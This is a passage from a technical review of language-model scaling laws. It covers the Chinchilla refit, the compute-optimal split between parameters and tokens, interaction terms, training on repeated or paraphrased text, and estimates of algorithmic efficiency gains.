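Both studies find that incomplete counting of computation contributed to the gap, but they disagree on how much. Part of the reason is that Kaplan's group reported two figures: the best model size grew as C^0.88 in the raw data and as C^0.73 after a correction for batch size. The 900-run study started from the raw figure, which left a larger gap to explain, and found that counting all the computation closed less than half of it. The other study tried to explain only the corrected figure. Once researchers count all the computation and train the small models properly, the sweeps agree on close to equal growth in model size and tokens.

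In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the model dimensions listed beside them. The gap averages 7.4 percent and reaches 15.2 percent. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter in all three.

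They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. When they multiplied every count by the same number, the best number of tokens per parameter still stayed constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, had a larger effect because it changes a small model's count proportionally much more than a large one's. The fitted α then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best number of tokens per parameter rose or fell with compute. Leaving embeddings out of the count is roughly this kind of error.

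### The refit of the additive law

One of Hoffmann's three methods, solving the additive law with its published constants, gave a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two gave ratios near 20, and Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour. Five runs with very few tokens for their size had strangely high losses, and the team left those out of the main fit. Here are the two sets of constants:

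| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The refit follows the recovered data much more closely. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the original fit was worse mainly because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The averaged values were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The printed paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the token term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

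Early stopping had also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave the growth rate of the best N as between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it would take about 600,000 training runs to obtain. Their own estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. Their best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

### The best split and the price of a lower loss

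The best split follows from the additive law with a little algebra. If the budget is C, then choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). The excess loss, the part above the floor, depends only on N:

excess loss = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

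At this point a 1 percent increase in parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as a 1 percent increase in tokens. Away from it, a lab could lower the loss for free by moving compute from the less useful of the two to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

When α and β are equal, both exponents on C are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. With the refit's constants, the exponents are 0.513 for parameters and 0.487 for tokens, so the ratio falls slowly, from about 23 tokens per parameter at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs to about 18 at Chinchilla's budget. For that budget the formula gives a model of 73 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion that DeepMind chose. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, and many developers train on far more tokens per parameter than the formula gives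 because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Putting the best N and D back into the law shows how the loss depends on compute. N^α and D^β both grow as C to the power αβ/(α+β), so both terms shrink at the same rate:

excess loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refit's constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178, so halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times as much compute. Hoffmann's original constants give an exponent of 0.155, so halving it takes about 88 times as much.

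Kaplan's group fitted the whole loss to compute, with no floor, and got an exponent of about 0.05. This is mostly consistent with the refit's exponent of 0.178, which applies only to the excess loss above the floor. At 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the refit puts the excess at 0.71 out of a total loss of 2.53, so 1 percent more compute lowers the excess by 0.178 percent and the total by 0.05 percent. At Chinchilla's budget, the same 1 percent lowers the total by only 0.014 percent. A formula without a floor can therefore fit well over Kaplan's range and still greatly overestimate the improvement from a run hundreds of times larger.

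According to the refit, a model at half or twice the best size for its compute budget needs 15 to 22 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A model four times too large, as Gopher was, or four times too small needs about twice the compute. In the refit, Gopher's excess loss is 0.182 and Chinchilla's is 0.157. A well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute.

### A hundred times the compute, spent three ways

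Suppose a lab has trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, close to the best split, and now has 100 times the compute. It could put all of it into parameters, all of it into tokens, or multiply both by ten. These are the losses that the refit gives:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
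| Parameters × 100 | 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.245 |
| Tokens × 100 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.357 | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| Both × 10 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

All three runs use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Increasing both model size and tokens removes 56 percent of the excess loss, while increasing only one removes about 40 percent.

The gap between balanced and one-sided growth widens as compute increases, because growth in one quantity leaves the other term unchanged. Training on 20 billion tokens keeps the token term at 0.356, so the loss can't drop below 2.173 however large the model is. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the limit is 2.174 however many tokens it processes. Most of the possible gain comes early. The first hundredfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.285, and the next hundredfold by only 0.057. Balanced growth passes both limits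 at about 49 times the starting compute, the same factor that halves both terms. Because the terms started out equal, halving both lowers the loss as much as eliminating one.

Only the balanced run falls inside the range of DeepMind's sweep, which included no model above about 16 billion parameters and no run above about 500 billion tokens. The losses for the lopsided runs are extrapolated from the formula beyond the range where it was tested.

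Extrapolation can go badly wrong even along the balanced line. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive law to four published sweeps by the standard method, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They extrapolated all these fits to 300 times each sweep's largest compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. For a given target loss, the highest and lowest compute estimates differed by a factor of 14 in one sweep and 146 in another.

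Some of this comes from poor fitting, since the standard method left the error between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. Better fitting doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In a synthetic example, two sets of constants that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit gave compute predictions that differed 75-fold.

This is because the constants can trade off against one another. A higher floor with a steeper fall and a lower floor with a gentler fall give almost the same losses within the sweep and diverge only at larger scale. So the factor of 49 is a fair estimate for a step within the sweep, such as from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. It is closer to a guess for halving Chinchilla's excess loss, which would take a run with more than 2,000 times the compute of the largest in the sweep.

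### Parameters and tokens interact

Under the additive law, a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it is trained on. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197 on both 20 billion and 2 trillion tokens. That seems doubtful, because a larger model should be able to get more out of more text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta.

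The study used two grids of model size and token count. Another research group had released the first, Farseer, which has 404 combinations ranging from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Meta trained the second, which has 134 combinations ranging from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and from 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

The test uses the mixed derivative of the loss, which measures how the gain from extra parameters (N) changes as tokens (D) increase. Any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D has a mixed derivative of zero. Videau and colleagues estimated the derivative on the Farseer grid without assuming a scaling law, by fitting a small curved surface to the runs around each point and reading off its slopes. It was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. Where it is negative, increasing parameters and tokens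 together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

The effect is weak in the middle of the grid, where the additive law works well. It is stronger at the corners, where a model has far too many or far too few tokens for its size. The additive law is off by several percent there, too high in some corners and too low in others.

Their replacement, the Skaling law, has one more constant:

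loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the additive law, and if k is below 1, reducing both terms in the brackets lowers the loss by more than the two separate reductions combined. For example, if both terms equal 1 and k is 0.4, the excess loss is 2^0.4, or 1.320. Halving one term gives 1.5^0.4, or 1.176, a drop of 0.143. Halving both gives 1, a drop of 0.320, which is more than twice as large. The fitted k was 0.41 on the Farseer grid and 0.31 on Meta's.

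Kaplan's group had already used an outer power in 2020, in a separate formula for models trained on a limited dataset until they stopped improving. That formula had no floor, and it tied the exponents for size and data to each other, whereas the Skaling law lets them vary independently.

Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to part of each grid and predicted the rest. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

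| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | Meta, additive | Meta, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

These small percentages matter a great deal because the loss changes so slowly with compute. According to the refit of the Chinchilla data, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 1.5 times the compute for a model of 10 billion parameters and about twice as much for a model of Chinchilla's size. A 5 percent error in the loss can make a compute estimate almost useless.

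The extra constant also reduces the compute the sweep needs. A lab can train small models for many different lengths and larger models only briefly, skipping the compute-heavy runs that train large models on many tokens. This cut the compute for the fit about tenfold on the Farseer grid and about fivefold on Meta's. Fitted this way, the Skaling law predicted the largest Meta runs with an error of 1.15 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the additive law.

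The Skaling law's advantage varies across sets of measurements. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the fitted k was 0.77, much nearer to 1, and the two laws did about equally well, though the Skaling law was slightly worse at predicting larger models. On the Farseer grid, it barely improved predictions for runs that were larger in both model size and tokens, but there were only seven such runs, and Meta's grid had three.

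Videau and colleagues also fitted the additive law to the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where the floor E cancels, and added E afterwards. This cut the law's error on those seven runs from 2.46 to 0.79 percent, lower than either earlier fit. Some of its trouble with extrapolation therefore comes from a badly estimated floor, not only from the missing interaction.

The floor is also uncertain in the Skaling law. The law's estimate of the floor, E, is 1.14 on Meta's grid and 0.03 on Farseer's, compared with 1.75 and 0.45 under the additive law. Videau and colleagues don't take the 0.03 to mean that the loss could fall almost to zero. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a floor from a term that shrinks very slowly.

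This also changes what "halving the excess loss" means. The exponent of loss against compute becomes kαβ/(α+β), and halving the excess on Meta's grid takes roughly 700 times the compute, compared with about 70 under the additive law fitted to the same runs. Most of the difference arises because the Skaling excess is measured from a much lower floor, so there is more of it to halve. Any compute multiplier for halving the excess loss depends on the formula and its floor, so total-loss targets are safer to compare.

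The formula for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens is the same under both laws, because raising the bracketed expression to a power doesn't move its minimum. But the fitted constants differ, so the best split does too. On the Farseer grid, the best number of tokens per parameter under the additive law rises slightly with compute, to about 380 at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. Under the Skaling law it falls to between 20 and 40, which agrees with direct estimates from the slopes of the loss.

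On Meta's own grid, the Skaling law gives the opposite trend, with the best ratio rising as compute grows. Videau and colleagues attribute the difference to each grid's data and architecture, and add that tuning the learning rate and batch size can change how strongly parameters and tokens appear to interact.

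## Experiments with limited text: dataset size apart from tokens processed

The Chinchilla runs never repeated a token, so dataset size U and tokens processed D were the same number. A lab that has used up its text can keep training only by repeating it or by having a model reword it. These derived tokens each take as many operations as a fresh token but may lower the loss by less. Researchers measure a derived token's worth in fresh tokens. If a model reads 1 billion tokens twice and ends with the loss it would have had after 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token was worth 0.9.

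### The four-epoch rule

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and others proposed a law that most later studies start from. They kept the additive loss law but replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)))

Here r is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. When r is small, the effective number of tokens is close to U × (1 + r), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a fresh one. As r grows, the effective number levels off at U × (1 + R*). Muennighoff et al. found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same number of fresh tokens, and later papers treat this as a rule.

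In this law R* is the same for every model and corpus. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, published in July 2026, Tian Qin, Kimia Hamidieh and David Alvarez-Melis tested that assumption. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and added up to 120 billion derived tokens, either repeats or paraphrases. They fitted the additive law to the single-epoch runs. For every other run they then solved for the worth, η, that makes this formula match the measured loss:

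loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η × U′)^β

U′ is the number of derived tokens, so r is now U′/U. The worth fell as r grew, and the total contribution of the derived tokens levelled off, as in the 2023 law:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

But the level depended on the model and the corpus:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

R* is the ceiling on what derived tokens can add, in multiples of the original corpus. For repetition, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41, so the ceiling falls as the model grows and as the fresh text per parameter increases. When Qin and colleagues predicted runs on repeated text that they had left out of the fit, the typical error was about 2.0 percent of the loss with this formula and 2.8 percent with a constant ceiling.

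### Four epochs at 3 billion parameters

Suppose a lab trains a model of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, or 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and goes through them four times. The fitted log K for repetition is 10.93. This is a natural logarithm, as the paper's appendix confirms, and in base 10 the ceiling would come out at about three million corpora. So

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(3 × 10^9) ≈ 0.72

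which makes R* about 2.06. Four epochs means three extra ones, so r is 3 and

η = (2.06/3) × (1 − e^(−3/2.06)) ≈ 0.53

The four epochs are worth 1 + 3 × 0.53, or about 2.6, epochs of fresh text. The lab therefore uses about 55 percent more compute than it would need to reach the same loss on fresh text.

The other fitted constants give the loss for this model. The last column shows what it would be if every token were fresh.

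| Epochs | Compute | Worth in fresh epochs | Loss, repeated text | Loss, fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1 | 2.116 | 2.116 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.79 | 2.040 | 2.028 |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 2.58 | 2.001 | 1.962 |
| 8 | 8.6 × 10^21 | 2.99 | 1.987 | 1.914 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.06 | 1.985 | 1.776 |

The fit leaves the loss floor uncertain, so the differences between rows are more trustworthy than the losses themselves.

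Qin and colleagues divide training into three regimes, which the table can illustrate. At losses between 2.116 and 1.985, the run is compute-bound, because more epochs still lower the loss. Between 1.985 and 1.776 it is data-bound, and only more fresh text lowers the loss. At 1.776 it is model-bound, and lowering the loss further requires a larger model.

The model in this example is five times the size of the largest one in the study, so the example goes well beyond the evidence. Qin and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent, or 5 percent once the fit included the 60-million-parameter models. Small errors in the loss become large errors in compute, so the law is more useful for showing the general pattern than for setting a compute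 budget. To get 90 percent of the way to the ceiling, Qin and colleagues recommend about four epochs at this size, but the published constants give nearly six.

### Paraphrased text

Qin and colleagues made the paraphrases by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times, as questions, frequently asked questions, tables or mathematics. Small models gained more from paraphrases than from repeats, but larger models gained more from repeats. By the formula, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the ceiling for a 30-million-parameter model is about 35 corpora with paraphrases and 14 with repetition. For a 600-million-parameter model, it is 0.7 with paraphrases and 4 with repetition. The two methods are about equal at 94 million parameters.

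The study's totals exclude the compute used to generate the paraphrases. Generating a token takes at least one forward pass through the paraphrasing model, or about 3.4 × 10^9 operations. Training a 600-million-parameter model on that token takes 3.6 × 10^9, so including generation would roughly double the compute. For a 30-million-parameter model, generation takes about 19 times as much compute as training. A lab can spread the generation compute across many models by training them on the same paraphrases, but for a single small model it would exceed the savings in most cases.

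### When more epochs raise the loss

A law with a ceiling implies that extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that has read the same text too often overfits, learning details peculiar to that text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's group fitted its law after removing most of the runs that overfit.

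Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + r))^β + P × r × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per token of text. A version with four fitted constants, in which each additional epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before, matches the data more closely.

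They tested the four-constant version by asking three laws how to spend the same compute on the same corpus, then training each recommended model. These are the results for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law, repeats count as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff's law | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

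The larger model with fewer epochs also did better at the two smaller budgets they tried. Muennighoff's group had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants Muennighoff's group took from DeepMind's sweep, which fit that group's own single-epoch runs poorly. When the constants are refitted to those runs, the two analyses agree.

Comparing every repeated run with measured losses on fresh text also avoids depending on a borrowed fit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) did this for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single epoch gives, which no value of η between 0 and 1 can produce.

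The extra loss compared with the same number of fresh tokens followed one formula across the grid, in bits per byte:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = r × N/U

The formula explains why four epochs looked safe. A model that processes 20 tokens per parameter over four epochs has 5 fresh tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and repetition raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte. The rule fails when model size changes but the corpus stays fixed, because z grows in proportion to model size. On 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs was about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters and about 4 for one of 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the text along with the model, at 2.5 fresh tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for every model size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

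A lab that takes its epoch count from a small model can use more compute to train a worse large model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a specialised corpus of 100 million tokens with general web text. On mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8, but a 520-million-parameter model did better with 8 in all twelve paired comparisons. The larger model's loss was about 0.5 lower with 8 passes than with 16, and training took half the compute.

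Chai and Xiong find that repeated tokens lose value more slowly when there is more text per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues find that they lose it faster. For the 3-billion-parameter example, repeated tokens fall to half the worth of fresh ones after about nine epochs under Chai and Xiong's formula, compared with just over four under Qin and colleagues'. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the method of inferring worth from a fitted law, because a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the number of tokens where the curve is nearly flat. When they applied that method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. That is a good reason to prefer the direct measurements, but both formulas extrapolate to reach 3 billion parameters. The training recipes also differed, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a setting that affects overfitting, and Chai and Xiong used none.

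### Recipes for rereading the same text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent. It also made single-epoch training worse, so it pays only when a lab repeats its text enough. These are the perplexities on 250 million tokens, with the model size and epochs that the law recommends in each case:

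| Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |

Doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 made the model slightly worse with the usual setting, but with the stronger setting the model was still improving.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batch size also matters. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably discourages memorisation. With 1 billion tokens and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Repacking the documents into new sequences for every epoch and changing how the model handles its embeddings then raised the best number to 32, and to 240 for a model of 153 million parameters.

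Chai and Xiong's best epoch counts for models of roughly these sizes, also on 1 billion tokens, were about 4 and 15. The corpora and optimizers differ, so not all of the gap comes from the settings that Min tuned. Still, the four-epoch rule clearly describes particular training recipes rather than a property of text. The order of the text matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of a corpus several times in a row instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although every token count stayed the same.

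Some training recipes use extra compute to get more from the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on both the original text and a copy with random words hidden, which roughly doubles the compute per step. With 200 to 400 million tokens of text, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, even when the models already used strong weight decay.

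Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, improves results further. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, trained on 200 million tokens, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text. Training five models of that size for 16 epochs each, the number they favoured for ensemble members, takes 80 times as much compute as training one for a single epoch. Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running one model, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the output of an eight-model ensemble and kept 83 percent of that ensemble's gain.

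### What a small corpus does to cost

Dataset size determines how much compute is worth using. For a given training recipe, a small corpus limits how low the loss can go, however much compute is used, and each further reduction takes more compute as the loss approaches that limit.

In the 3-billion-parameter example, the second epoch lowers the loss by 0.076. Epochs five to eight use four times as much compute and lower it by 0.014 in total, so each unit of loss reduction requires about 20 times as much. Fresh text also has diminishing returns, but the factor in the same comparison is only about 7.

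Kim and colleagues measured the approach to the limit by fixing the corpus at 200 million tokens and ignoring compute. With weight decay up to 32 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily with model size, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, only about 0.035 of possible improvement remains. A model ten times larger would get nearly all of it, and one a hundred times larger would do almost no better.

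The limit of 3.43 depends on the recipe as well as the corpus. Kim and colleagues report a best loss of 3.75 for the standard recipe and estimate 3.17 for ensembles with unlimited members of unlimited size. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match that estimate, which is rough because it extrapolates from small models to unlimited size and membership. More text lowers the limit under any of these recipes. In the fit by Xu and colleagues, a model of unlimited size would reach a loss of about 3.31 on 100 million tokens, 3.06 on 200 million and 2.83 on 400 million.

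Without weight decay, Chai and Xiong predict that the lowest loss on 500 million tokens comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. On 1 billion tokens, the best model has 297 million parameters and trains for 5.6 epochs, which takes about 1.0 × 10^19 FLOPs. Doubling the text nearly quadruples the useful compute because the best model size also grows almost in proportion to the text. Within the range they tested, any compute beyond those amounts raises the loss.

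Text can also cost money, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) accounts for this with a law that counts examples seen separately from unique examples. If text is free, the cheapest plan is the same as Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan uses a smaller corpus and more epochs, spending more on compute to save on text.

At large scale, training time may be a tighter limit than money, because small batches require many updates that must run one after another. Min extrapolated to a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens and got about 214 epochs, or 9 × 10^26 FLOPs. That run would take 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the estimate is only an illustration, but a lab with a deadline would have to use larger batches or stop earlier and accept a higher loss.

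## Experiments that change the training recipe at fixed compute

A scaling law fitted to one training recipe gives the wrong FLOP count for another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

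Researchers express such differences as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better recipe cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old recipe reaches some loss with C FLOPs, the new one reaches it with C/f(C) FLOPs.

According to the refit of the Chinchilla data, reaching a loss of 2.131 with DeepMind's recipe takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs. A lab with a recipe three times as compute-efficient needs only 4 × 10^21 FLOPs. Any conversion from performance to FLOPs therefore holds for only one recipe and goes out of date when a better one appears.

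The gain may also depend on scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes, excess loss against compute is roughly a straight line for each recipe. The gain is the same at every scale if the two lines are parallel, but it grows with compute if the new recipe's line is steeper, and a measurement on small models will then understate the gain for larger ones.

### Single changes to a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained it on web text at 20 tokens per parameter, and swapped one component at a time. They retuned the learning rate for each version and measured the FLOPs it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so the models were very weak.

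| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers before each block of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Replace plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Encode word order by rotation (rotary) instead of fixed waves (sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Use the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Switch between common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

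None of these changes halves the compute. To test whether the gains multiply, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components. If they did, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured gain was a factor of 1.33.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant kind of language-modelling network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted total gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

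Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does more harm in a modern design than in its original one because the surrounding components no longer suit it. Some of the shortfall comes from their method, because they took the combined gains from curves fitted across many model sizes. When they used individual training runs instead, the combined gain was 2.7 in the Retro comparison and 5.9 in the LSTM comparison. Both are still below the predictions, so a lab can't estimate the gain of a whole recipe by multiplying the published gains of its parts.

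### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9-fold gap holds only at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, the gap was 29-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a line to each family's results after subtracting a loss floor of 1.9.

The gap widens because the Transformer's excess loss falls as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.39, so when a Transformer gets 10 times the compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to keep up, and the gap grows by a factor of 2.4. The modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, and changing the optimizer had little effect on it.

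The gain from changing how a lab splits its compute can also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues used the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper to calculate what a lab saves by switching from Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's. Their calculation assumes the additive law is correct. The last column of the table repeats it with the constants from Besiroglu's refit.

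| Compute under Kaplan's split | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refit constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 8 |

The choice between the two rules hardly matters at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, but at 10^24 Kaplan's split wastes most of the compute, though how much depends on which fit is right.

### The estimate of 22,000

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from historical records of 231 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older news corpus. They fitted the additive law to these records, assuming that the effective number of parameters and the effective number of tokens both grow exponentially with a model's publication date. The speed of that growth measures how quickly recipes improve.

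By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the conference version gives a wider 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000, and they warn that recent inventions might do little for very small models.

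The small-scale experiments give a far lower total. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their measured 7.9 by estimates from other studies of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which makes about 76. When they extend their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the total is much larger:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs |
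|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes together | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

That is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, without counting better data or tokenizers. Both results can therefore be right. The historical records cover models whose compute rose over time, so an invention whose advantage grows with compute produces the same pattern as a steady series of new inventions. Ho's fit could not separate the two. It gave the Transformer a gain of only 7.2, almost the same at every scale, and attributed the rest of the improvement to time.

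The reconciliation depends on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the largest LSTM took roughly 10^17 FLOPs to train. If the difference between the two slopes is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, and the lines still match the data at 10^16 FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings could narrow the gap.

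The historical estimate is uncertain too. Epoch AI collected published estimates of how fast training software improves, which range from factors of 1.1 to 300 a year. One problem is that Ho's method relies on the assumption that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Correcting for that could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

The measured gain also depends on which old recipe is the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the compute keeps growing. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant gain of 2 and no annual improvement. A lab that already trains Transformers can't get the gain over LSTMs again.

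### Tokenizers, and why to count bytes

Changing the tokenizer changes the number of tokens without changing the text. If each token covers twice as many bytes, the corpus has half as many tokens, and a model of the same size can process it with half the compute. The lab can use the saved compute for a larger model, more text or both. A rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives no guidance here, because each token now covers a different amount of text.

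Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested this with 988 models that group bytes into tokens internally, a design that let the team set the average token length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters. They added 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. The models had 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters and used 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. As in DeepMind's fixed-budget runs, the team varied the model size at each budget and looked for the lowest loss. They fitted the best amount of text, in bytes, as

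best bytes = B₀ × C^α × T^β

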